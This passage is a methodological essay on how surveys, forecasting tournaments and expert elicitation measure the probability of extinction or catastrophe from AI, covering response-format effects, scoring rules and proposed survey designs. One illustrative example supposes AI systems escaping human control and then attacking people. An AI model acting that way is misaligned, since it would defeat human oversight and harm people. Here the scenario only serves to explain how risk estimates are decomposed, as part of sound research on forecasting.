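|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 50% |

In this table, an answer of 10% corresponds to a belief of 1.2%, an answer of 50% corresponds to a belief of 50%, and no gap appears anywhere. The assumption that answers shrink halfway to 50% is arbitrary, and nobody has measured how far AI researchers shrink their answers about extinction. The table shows only that the spread of high answers is compatible with a large distortion at the low end. Titotal would need much more shrinkage than this, because an answer of 5% would still correspond to a belief of about 1 in 360, which is more than 40,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million.

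#### A single study

Grace notes that, as far as she knows, only one study has found that answers fall enormously in the 1-in-X format. She adds that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. Both points are right. Nobody has repeated that experiment with AI researchers.

The size of the effect may be unique, but other studies have found smaller effects in the same direction. The magnifier scale lowered estimates for sextuplets a thousandfold, and a scale with more small values halved forensic clinicians' estimates of the probability of violence, even though the clinicians were experts judging cases from their own field. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they suggest that expertise in AI and quantitative training may reduce it.

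Training doesn't prevent all mistakes with percentages. For the questions about dates, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 people because they said a milestone became less likely to have happened as time went on, which is impossible, since anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. They also discarded some answers from 67 people whose three probabilities added up to 100%, apparently because these people had divided 100% among the dates as if they were separate outcomes. Most respondents made neither mistake, but a person can understand percentages and still have no clear idea of the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000.

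#### People who have thought more

Grace's remaining reply is that people who had thought more about AI should already have come across examples of rare events, yet they gave similar or higher answers. The median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

Another result in the paper, which appears to support this even more strongly, is probably an error. According to one table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Those add up to about 1,000 people. But only about 1,030 people in the whole sample of 2,704 gave it 10% or more, which leaves about 30 of the 970 in the middle group. That is 3%, which is hard to believe when the shares in the other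 two groups were so much higher. A separate table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The medians of 9% and 5% for the extinction questions are safer evidence.

Even these figures compare different people, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worry may make some people think more. Suppose 50 researchers start with an estimate of 2% and 50 with an estimate of 20%. Ten from the first group and 40 from the second then think hard, which halves their estimates to 1% and 10%. The median is now 10% among those who thought hard and 2% among those who didn't, even though thinking hard lowered the estimate of everyone who did it.

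Researchers who read about AI risk will see few figures for rare events such as lightning deaths, but many estimates of 10% or 50% from colleagues. Those estimates can also act as anchors.

Still, the reply has some merit. If a little reflection could lower an honest estimate of 5% to 1 in 15 million, many of the people who had reflected most should give tiny estimates, and selection would have to be very strong for the median to be 9% anyway. Selection could much more easily hide a smaller drop, such as one from 5% to 1%. Researchers could measure the effect of reflection directly by questioning the same people before and after they had studied both the arguments about AI and the frequencies of some rare events.

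## Forecasting tournaments and panels whose answers can be scored

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, a tournament in which 169 people debated threats to humanity for several months and answered 172 questions about them. That should have given them time to reconsider a careless answer of 5%. Some of the questions have since been resolved, so the institute can also check how accurate the forecasts were.

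Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to work out what they believe and report it accurately. Scores may also show whose estimates to trust on questions that can't be scored. Both advantages shrink as probabilities approach zero.

### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 80 superforecasters. The institute acknowledged in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the superforecasters had earned their record over short time horizons. Everyone received background material, including any earlier estimates by experts. Participants then discussed the questions in teams and could change their forecasts.

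| Human extinction caused by AI by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Second answer divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The median superforecaster, answering in percentages, put the risk by 2030 at one in a million. Even the median graduate in the institute's public survey answered 0.001% for 2030. These answers count against the idea that a percentage question always draws answers into the range from 1 to 99. But asking about three dates may have helped, because someone who answers 1% for 2050 needs a smaller number for 2030 and has to use decimals.

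The two groups disagreed most about 2100 when the gap is measured in percentage points (2.6 points), but most about 2030 when it is measured as a ratio.

The earlier estimates in the background material could also have anchored the superforecasters' answers. If those estimates included the medians of 2% and 5% from previous surveys of AI researchers, they would have pulled the answers up.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, although the institute rewarded persuasive arguments. People who weigh evidence by the rules of probability should agree more as they share what they know. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for support for what they already thought, which is easier when no outcome can prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried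 about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

An estimate of several percent can persist through months of discussion, which makes it less likely that such answers are only first impulses. But participants answered in percentages throughout, so the tournament didn't test whether a different response format would change their estimates.

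### A spread of eleven orders of magnitude

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero, and some people wrote exactly 0. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. Fifteen specialists in existential risk generally agreed more closely, but their answers still differed by one or two orders of magnitude.

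By the rules of probability, no evidence could raise a credence of exactly 0. Few people can be that certain about AI, so most of the zeros probably stand for a number too small to bother writing out.

The lowest answers may also exaggerate the disagreement. Answers of 0.0001% and 0.0000000001% differ by a factor of a million, but it's hard to think of anything the two respondents would do differently. People who answer 0.1% and 50% plainly disagree about AI, even though their answers differ by a factor of only 500.

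With answers this far apart, the choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is 11.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five probabilities) is about 0.3%. A newspaper could accurately report the group's average as 1 in 9, 1 in 100 or 1 in 330.

If the most sceptical forecaster writes 0 instead of 0.0001%, the product of the forecasts becomes zero, and so does their geometric mean. An analyst can avoid this by replacing the zero with a small number, but then the result depends on which number they pick.

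| Lowest of the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0%, unchanged | 11.2% | 1% | 0% |
| 0%, replaced by 0.01% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.76% |
| 0%, replaced by 1 in a quadrillion | 11.2% | 1% | 0.005% |

The two replacements produce geometric means that differ by a factor of about 160, though nobody's opinion has changed. The geometric mean gives a drop from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million as much weight as a drop from 50% to 5%, which makes sense only if people who type such tiny numbers mean them.

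The mean has the opposite weakness. One superforecaster at first put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. Among 80 people, that answer alone adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the mean, more than 2,000 times the group's median. The median is the safest of the three when the extreme answers are hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that anyone answered 0 or 21.9%.

### Thirty-eight questions with outcomes

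By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the XPT's questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

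But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predict no change or continue the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also give extinction a probability of zero, and it would score perfectly on that question every year until extinction occurred.

The largest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

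| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this is valid only if the outcomes were independent. The same advances in language models contributed to all four, so together they provide little more evidence than a single outcome, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

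Low probabilities can also be too low, as the forecasters' 2.3% for AI winning the gold medal shows. By contrast, people who estimate their chance of having sextuplets or dying of flu give figures that are far too high. An event with a probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries, so the medal alone would prove little, but the forecasters underestimated AI on all four outcomes. The medal is also an imperfect test of how people use small percentages, because forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, and the institute probably calculated the 2.3% from those dates.

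Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also made the larger error about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Because experts expected more progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect progress, although different experts answered the two sets of questions.

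None of this shows that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction is too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. But if worried and unworried participants made similar forecasts for the next few years, scoring those forecasts can't show which group is right about 2100.

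A forecaster who misjudges how fast AI improves may also still be right about how dangerous it is. XPT superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction when asked to assume that highly capable AI would arrive by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, or half the experts' median. Disagreement about the speed of AI therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between the groups.

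### Why scores say little about probabilities near zero

The institute began a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. About once a month, LEAP surveys 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they use only proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they believe.

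For yes-or-no events, forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic score if it happens |
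|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

The Brier score penalizes a hundredfold error near zero about as much as a one-point error in the middle of the scale. Answering 1% when the true probability is 0.01% makes the expected score worse by 0.000098, compared with 0.0001 for answering 51% when the true probability is 50%. Forecasters who want a good score therefore have little reason to think about whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%.

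The logarithmic score gives forecasters more reason to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Writing 1% when the truth is 0.01% adds 0.0095 to the expected penalty, nearly 50 times as much as the one-point error does under that rule. Writing 0.01% when the truth is 1% adds 0.036. A forecaster who writes 0 for an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. But this rule too needs a great many questions before the expected differences show up in actual scores.

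If each of n independent events has a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.99ⁿ, which is 68% for 38 events. So even if all the XPT's resolved questions had been about events forecast at 1%, and none had happened, the result would have been consistent with the forecasts. The chance of no events falls below 5%, the usual level for rejecting a hypothesis, only at 299 events.

When an event does not happen, that outcome was about 1.01 times as likely under a forecast of 0.01% as under a forecast of 1%. When the event does happen, that outcome was 100 times as likely under the forecast of 1%. One occurrence therefore outweighs about 460 non-occurrences, so a single event can undo a forecaster's excellent record.

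Three hundred independent questions about rare events are also hard to find. If 300 questions about AI came in ten groups of 30, and every question in a group had to turn out the same way, they would provide only as much evidence as ten independent questions. Even if every forecast of 1% were correct, there would then be a 90% chance that none of the events happened.

Murphy and colleagues note that large rewards for the top performers may encourage people to give forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance of happening can write 0 and expect a 99% chance of beating every rival who shares that belief and reports it honestly. For extinction, a forecaster who writes 0 has no prize to lose, since nobody could collect one if it happened. The institute therefore rewarded XPT participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal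 scoring.

### A share of panellists reported as a probability

A question can be scorable and still measure the wrong thing. LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, in which AI is a capable assistant; moderate, in which it is an effective collaborator; and rapid, in which it can compete with and surpass the best human minds. Respondents then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

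The experts' mean answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues used means so that the three figures would add up to 100%. In their November 2025 report, they wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. The institute originally used the same wording in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If Joe Biden is forecast to get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 90%.

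Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because people judge progress differently. The expert would then answer 20% when asked for the probability of rapid progress, but 30% when asked for the expected share of the panel that will choose "rapid".

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 20% |
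| How likely is it that "rapid" will get the most votes? | 20% |
| What share of votes will "rapid" get, averaged over both futures? | 30% |
| What share will it get in the more likely future? | 15% |

Murphy and colleagues score single-number estimates by squared error, so this expert's best answer would be 30%. That answer would equal the expert's probability of rapid progress only by coincidence, or if the expert were sure that the whole panel would agree and be right.

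The mistake changes the figure modestly for a scenario with a probability in the tens of percent, but could change it greatly for a rare one. If the expert gave rapid progress a 0.1% chance but thought 5% of panellists would choose it even if it didn't happen, the expected share would be about 5.1%. Reporting that share as a probability would inflate the expert's 0.1% fiftyfold.

The institute had changed the wording by 2 December 2025, after titotal had also made the argument. Both the report and *Introducing LEAP* now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

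The new wording matches the question, but it can't change how respondents understood the question. David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel, admitted that he had missed the difference between a scenario's share of the panel and its chance of getting the most votes. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped a question about AI in schools because respondents read it in opposing ways.

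Connacher Murphy, replying to Bouchard in a personal capacity, defended the decision to ask about the panel's future opinion. This lets the institute score forecasts and reward accuracy on a matter that has no objective answer. That is a real advantage, but even a skilled forecaster misread the question about future opinion. A separate question asking for each person's own probability would have avoided the problem, though nobody could have scored it.

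### Whether the slowest scenario was an anchor

Bouchard originally complained about the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also plan a family holiday like a good travel agent, and robots can load the dishwasher in some homes. In November 2025, Bouchard thought this was already close to human-level AI. If respondents see so much progress described as slow, they may conclude that the researchers regard it as the minimum, and raise their own expectations. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI more or less stopped improving.

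Murphy answered that respondents had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some people had told the institute that AI had already reached that scenario's level. Adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer, which also harms the answers. Other questions left room for very low expectations. In one, respondents compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, on a scale that started at a leading brand of windshield wipers.

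Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that the experts' answers didn't look distorted, because if they had thought the slow scenario was wildly ambitious, they should have given it far more than 28%. Bouchard replied that this can't rule out anchoring, which might be why the figure was only 28%. If the figure had been 95%, Bouchard argued, someone could have claimed just as easily that the wording hadn't misled respondents.

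Bouchard is right that asking only one version of a question can't show how that version affects the answers. A split-ballot experiment could, if half the panel saw a lowest scenario with no progress. The slow scenario could shift answers even if it was realistic, as the true figures for deaths by electrocution and by car did. Murphy said the institute was including tests of such effects in LEAP and would publish more about them.

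LEAP's questions also contain figures that could act as anchors. Before predicting what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, respondents read that the current share was 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert predicted 18%, and it is unknown what the prediction would have been if respondents had seen the newer figure.

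### The 2026 catastrophe forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked directly about catastrophes. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would now mean over 800 million deaths. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe if AI progress by 2030 were slow, and if it were rapid.

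| AI-related catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Second answer divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, though it is easy to misquote as the experts' overall estimate of the risk from AI. Each expert's overall estimate depends on how likely they think rapid progress is. Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 28%, 49% and 23% to slow, moderate and rapid progress, and accepts the median risk estimates for slow and rapid progress. If the risk with moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the expert's overall probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. The probabilities assigned to the three rates of progress are only an illustration, since the LEAP figures they come from were predicted shares of a panel, not probabilities.

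Catastrophe is also a much broader category than extinction. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.13% that AI would cause a catastrophe of this size by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction. The LEAP forecasts therefore can't show whether experts have become more worried since the XPT's AI experts put extinction at 3%, or are more worried than the AI researchers who answered 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

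Asking about both scenarios may have widened the gap between them. A person who answers 2% for slow progress and is then asked about rapid progress knows that the researcher expects a different number, and the next round numbers are 5% and 10%. The written explanations suggest that the format doesn't explain the whole gap, because both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. To measure the effect, the institute could show each respondent only one scenario, chosen at random.

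The institute also divided each person's answer for AI by their answer for a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI if AI progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow. These shares may be more reliable than the probabilities themselves. If all of a person's answers were three times too large, the error would cancel out in the division, though it would not cancel out fully if they had moved every answer towards 50%.

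The same survey also asked about a smaller disaster that forecasters consider likely enough for a score to be informative. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, a forecast of 62% will have a Brier score of 0.14 and a forecast of 35% will have a score of 0.42. That gap is about 2,800 times the gap between the scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.01% when an event doesn't happen. A good forecaster could still score badly on this one outcome by chance.

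A question with a clear deadline can still be ambiguous about what counts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

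## Designs that reduce the distortion

Designing a survey that produces lower answers about extinction is much easier than showing that the lower answers are better. A design improves accuracy if it brings estimates closer to known frequencies, such as yearly deaths from lightning. It improves validity if people's answers agree better with their other judgments or with what they later do. A design that does neither can still show how much the format affects answers, but gives no reason to prefer the new ones.

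| Design | Best available test | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged scale for people who answer between 0 and 1% | A survey about swine flu | Answers predicted attitudes and reported behaviour better |
| List of comparison events | Three experiments on hazards | Fewer gross overestimates of rare events, but no gain in validity |
| A range first, then a best estimate | One experiment with nine tests of accuracy | Nothing clear |
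| Weighting or adjusting answers by their coherence | Studies of questions with known answers | Accuracy, in some studies |
| Training in forecasting | A four-year forecasting tournament | Accuracy |
| Scale with words and numbers | Interviews with two cancer specialists | Speed and comfort |
| Rewards for predicting other forecasters' answers | Short-range forecasts | Nothing directly, but these scores closely track ordinary accuracy scores |

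Only the tests in the first two rows were specifically about rare events.

### Asking for the order of magnitude first

In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Stan Pinsent proposed asking for a probability in two steps. Respondents would first choose a range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They would have to decide whether they meant 1% or 0.01% before they could default to a round number such as 5%. They also wouldn't need to know how likely a lightning strike is, as they would if asked to compare the event with one.

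There seems to be no direct test of this two-step approach on extreme probabilities. The nearest is *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. One group gave their best judgment first, while another gave it after stating a lower bound, an upper bound and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The order made no significant difference in eight of nine tests. Even if order had no effect, nine independent tests at the 5% threshold would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. But the participants weren't choosing between orders of magnitude, so two steps might still help someone who would otherwise never consider 0.01%.

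The drawback is that the choice of ranges can affect the answers. Suppose a survey offers eight ranges, from "more than 1 in 10" down to "less than 1 in 10 million". Six of the eight cover probabilities below 1%, so a respondent who has no idea and picks something near the middle will report about 1 in 10,000. The same respondent would have reported about 50% on the seven ranges in the Harvard survey.

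Logarithmic scales may also make it harder for people to rule out unlikely outcomes. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), forecasters assigned some probability to nearly impossible outcomes. The paper tentatively attributes this to the logarithmic scale, because forecasts on an ordinary scale tended to cluster around a single value. This explanation was proposed after the fact and not tested experimentally, and the scale measured the size of the outbreak rather than its probability.

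Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest giving respondents a probability and asking them to choose the matching cut-off. A researcher might ask what number of deaths caused by AI by 2050 has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. Someone who answers 20 million has implied that the chance of 800 million deaths is below 1%, without picking a tiny probability from a list. But respondents still have to understand what 1% means, and if the questions continue down to 0.1%, those numbers may also act as hints.

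Another proposed design divides an unlikely event into steps. For example, an expert might give a 20% chance that AI systems escape human control, a 10% chance that they then attack people, and a 5% chance that such an attack kills more than a tenth of humanity. Multiplying these gives 0.1%, though the expert never had to name a number below 5%. But errors also multiply, so if each answer is twice as high as it should be, the result is eight times too high. If the expert forgets another route to catastrophe, the result is too low.

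Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the institute's post, guessed that forecasters would give much lower estimates of extinction if they worked through separate questions. That may be true when the questions cover successive steps toward extinction. But splitting extinction into alternative causes and adding up their probabilities usually raises the estimate, as support theory predicts. A researcher can therefore push the estimate in either direction by choosing how to divide the event, so a lower estimate doesn't show that the division is better.

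### Comparing the event with others of known probability

Comparison events can show people what a chance of 1 in 100,000 is like. Persoskie and Downs (2015) tested such comparisons in three experiments, reported in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*. People saw a risk ladder, which lists other risks with their probabilities, in the first experiment and comparison risks in the other two. They gave their own estimates in formats such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000".

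The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events and changed estimates of more common hazards less. This improved accuracy, and the smaller change for common hazards suggests that the lists didn't simply lower every answer. But the choice of format still strongly affected the answers, and the comparisons did not weaken that effect. People's estimates also didn't correlate any better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. Persoskie and Downs's results therefore give some support to using examples, but they also suggest that the ten examples in the public survey on extinction didn't remove the influence of the 1-in-X format on its answers.

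In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute suggested asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike. But Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment produced anchoring with this kind of question. A researcher could measure this effect by starting half the respondents at 1 in 10 and the other half at 1 in a million, then raising or lowering the comparison value after each answer. If the two halves reach different final estimates, the starting value has influenced them.

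Balancing the examples might help. A list that runs from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million contains only small probabilities, so it hints that the answer is small. Adding an equally near-certain event for every rare one would put the middle of the list at 50%, both in percentages and in log-odds. Coins and cards make this easy:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Twenty coin tosses all land heads | About 1 in a million |
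| Ten coin tosses all land heads | About 0.1% |
| A card from a full pack is an ace | 7.7% |
| One coin toss lands heads | 50% |
| A card from a full pack is not an ace | 92.3% |
| Ten coin tosses include at least one tail | About 99.9% |
| Twenty coin tosses include at least one tail | About 99.9999% |

Such a list takes longer to read, and there is no evidence yet that it improves answers. But its probabilities are exact and don't frighten respondents.

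Real hazards are more vivid but harder to match to the question. A hazard that kills one person in a million each year carries a risk of about 1 in 42,000 over 24 years. If a survey prints the yearly figure beside a question about 2050, people may compare a one-year risk with a 24-year risk.

Comparisons do not prevent contradictions either. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) points out that people's comparisons routinely break basic rules of probability, and that checking them thoroughly takes very many questions. Five basic outcomes can combine into 32 events, giving 496 pairs to compare.

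### Second questions that test the first answer

A survey can test whether answers are coherent by asking for the probability of extinction and, later, for the probability of survival. The best evidence for using such checks comes from questions with known answers. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues describe earlier research in which group estimates became more accurate when researchers gave more weight to people with coherent answers. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) reports that adjusting people's answers until they obey the rules of probability can also improve accuracy.

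These findings are encouraging, but Wright and colleagues found no link between coherence and accuracy in two studies, and it's unclear how to adjust extreme probabilities so that they sum to 100%. Suppose a respondent answers 5% for extinction and 99% for survival. Subtracting two points from each answer gives 3% for extinction, while scaling both down in proportion gives 4.8%. The two answers imply extinction probabilities of 5% and 1%, and averaging these in log-odds gives 2.3%.

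Pinsent suggested letting respondents correct their own answers. If someone puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and extinction from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the survey could show them that their answers make natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk, and let them change either number. This uses the respondent's own judgment, but they may change whichever number is easier to change. Researchers should keep the original answers as well.

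Answers of 0%, 1% and 50% are worth following up because each has several common meanings. After an answer of 50%, the survey can ask whether the person thinks the event is as likely as not or just doesn't know. After an answer of 0% or 1%, it can offer a finer scale. The swine flu survey is the best test of the finer scale.

People also take a follow-up question as a sign that the researcher doubts their answer. If only certain answers trigger a follow-up, that doubt is applied unevenly. Someone who wrote 0 can only keep that answer or raise it, while someone who wrote 5 but meant "hardly any chance" is never asked to reconsider. It would be fairer to ask everyone what their number meant.

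### Structured expert elicitation

Structured expert elicitation is a planned way to get estimates from specialists, usually with some combination of training, written reasons, discussion and revision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, Granger Morgan (2014) values the method but warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for research. Researchers have to prepare a protocol, summarize the evidence and test the questions, which can take many months.

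Morgan recommends asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate, then asking the expert to explain how the truth could lie outside that range. The nine tests of range-first questions give little support for asking for the range first, but they did not test asking for the explanation. He also cautions against combining the answers of experts who disagree about how the world works. If one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% and another at 0.1%, their average is about 25%, which neither believes.

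#### Training and the design of the scale

Some of the best evidence is for training. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports an experiment in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11%. The Brier score hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.01%, so this result shows that training improves forecasting in general but doesn't show that it improves the use of tiny probabilities.

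Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasters to practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, but they acknowledge that skills learned on one kind of problem often fail to transfer to another. Researchers are still studying which kinds of training help. In their 2025 *Forecasting Training Survey*, Barker, Karger and colleagues invited people to predict how much different training modules would improve accuracy.

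The scale matters for experts too. In the late 1990s, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues needed about a thousand probabilities from two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute for a computer model of oesophageal cancer. They tried standard methods for over a year without success (*How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, 1999). When the specialists marked several probabilities on one plain line, they tended to space the marks to look neat. The specialists found it nearly impossible to imagine a hundred patients with the same rare features, and choosing between lotteries took too long.

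The researchers then described each case in ordinary language and put a separate scale of numbers and words beside it. They had chosen the words through four studies, in which "probable" corresponded to about 85%, "uncertain" to about 25% and "improbable" to about 15%. The specialists, who found the scale comfortable, could now give 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. They relied more on the words when they were unsure.

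When van der Gaag and colleagues tried the model on 155 patients, it gave the recorded cancer stage for 94 of them, or 61%. They call this encouraging for rough first estimates. But they had no other set of probabilities to compare it with, so the result doesn't show that the scale made the specialists more accurate.

The specialists also misunderstood the word "improbable". They read it as 5% or less instead of 15%, because oncologists rarely tell patients that something is impossible. The numbers beside the words let them correct for this. The scale had hardly any room for probabilities very close to 0 or 100%. The specialists said they didn't need them, but experts on human extinction might well.

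#### Discussion and private revision

Talking to colleagues can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also make people conform. The IDEA protocol ("Investigate", "Discuss", "Estimate" and "Aggregate") is meant to let experts correct misunderstandings without pressure to conform. Experts make private estimates, discuss them without having to agree, and then revise them in private. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the protocol to study AI and cybercrime, and cited research in which it improved accuracy.

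The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of an AI model. Each of five questions named a different hacking task as the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes to solve the first task and five and a half hours to solve the last. For each question, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read it and write an estimate with a short reason, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates.

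The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates for the second task show what discussion did.

| | Range before discussion | Range after discussion | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, four experts | 35–55% | 35–45% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Group B, three experts | 25–30% | 27–28% | 27% | 28% |

Agreement grew within each group, but the gap between the two groups narrowed only from about 16 points to 14. Group A came to see the tasks as a good sign of real hacking ability, while group B thought real attacks were much messier. If the researchers had used a single group, they might have mistaken its agreement for evidence. On the first task, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The discussion may have cleared up a mistake, or the expert may have given in to the others.

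Some participants said afterwards that they had felt a pull to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Estimates rose from 30–35% for current models to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Some increase was reasonable, since a more capable model should help criminals more, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the order. The pull was not overwhelming, since two members of group A lowered their estimates between the second and third tasks.

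Randomizing the order of the tasks would help, but an expert who sees several tasks will still compare them. Showing each expert only one task would avoid this but require many more experts. In the study by Murray and colleagues, only seven experts answered every question, and two people's answers were excluded because they had misunderstood what they were estimating. Everyone had also read that the chance of success without AI was 25%, which may have anchored their estimates.

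#### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the researcher knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 questions, the truth should fall below the lowest value once, in each of the two middle ranges nine times and above the highest value once.

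To measure how far an expert departs from this pattern, Cooke's method calculates

2n × Σ s × ln(s / p),

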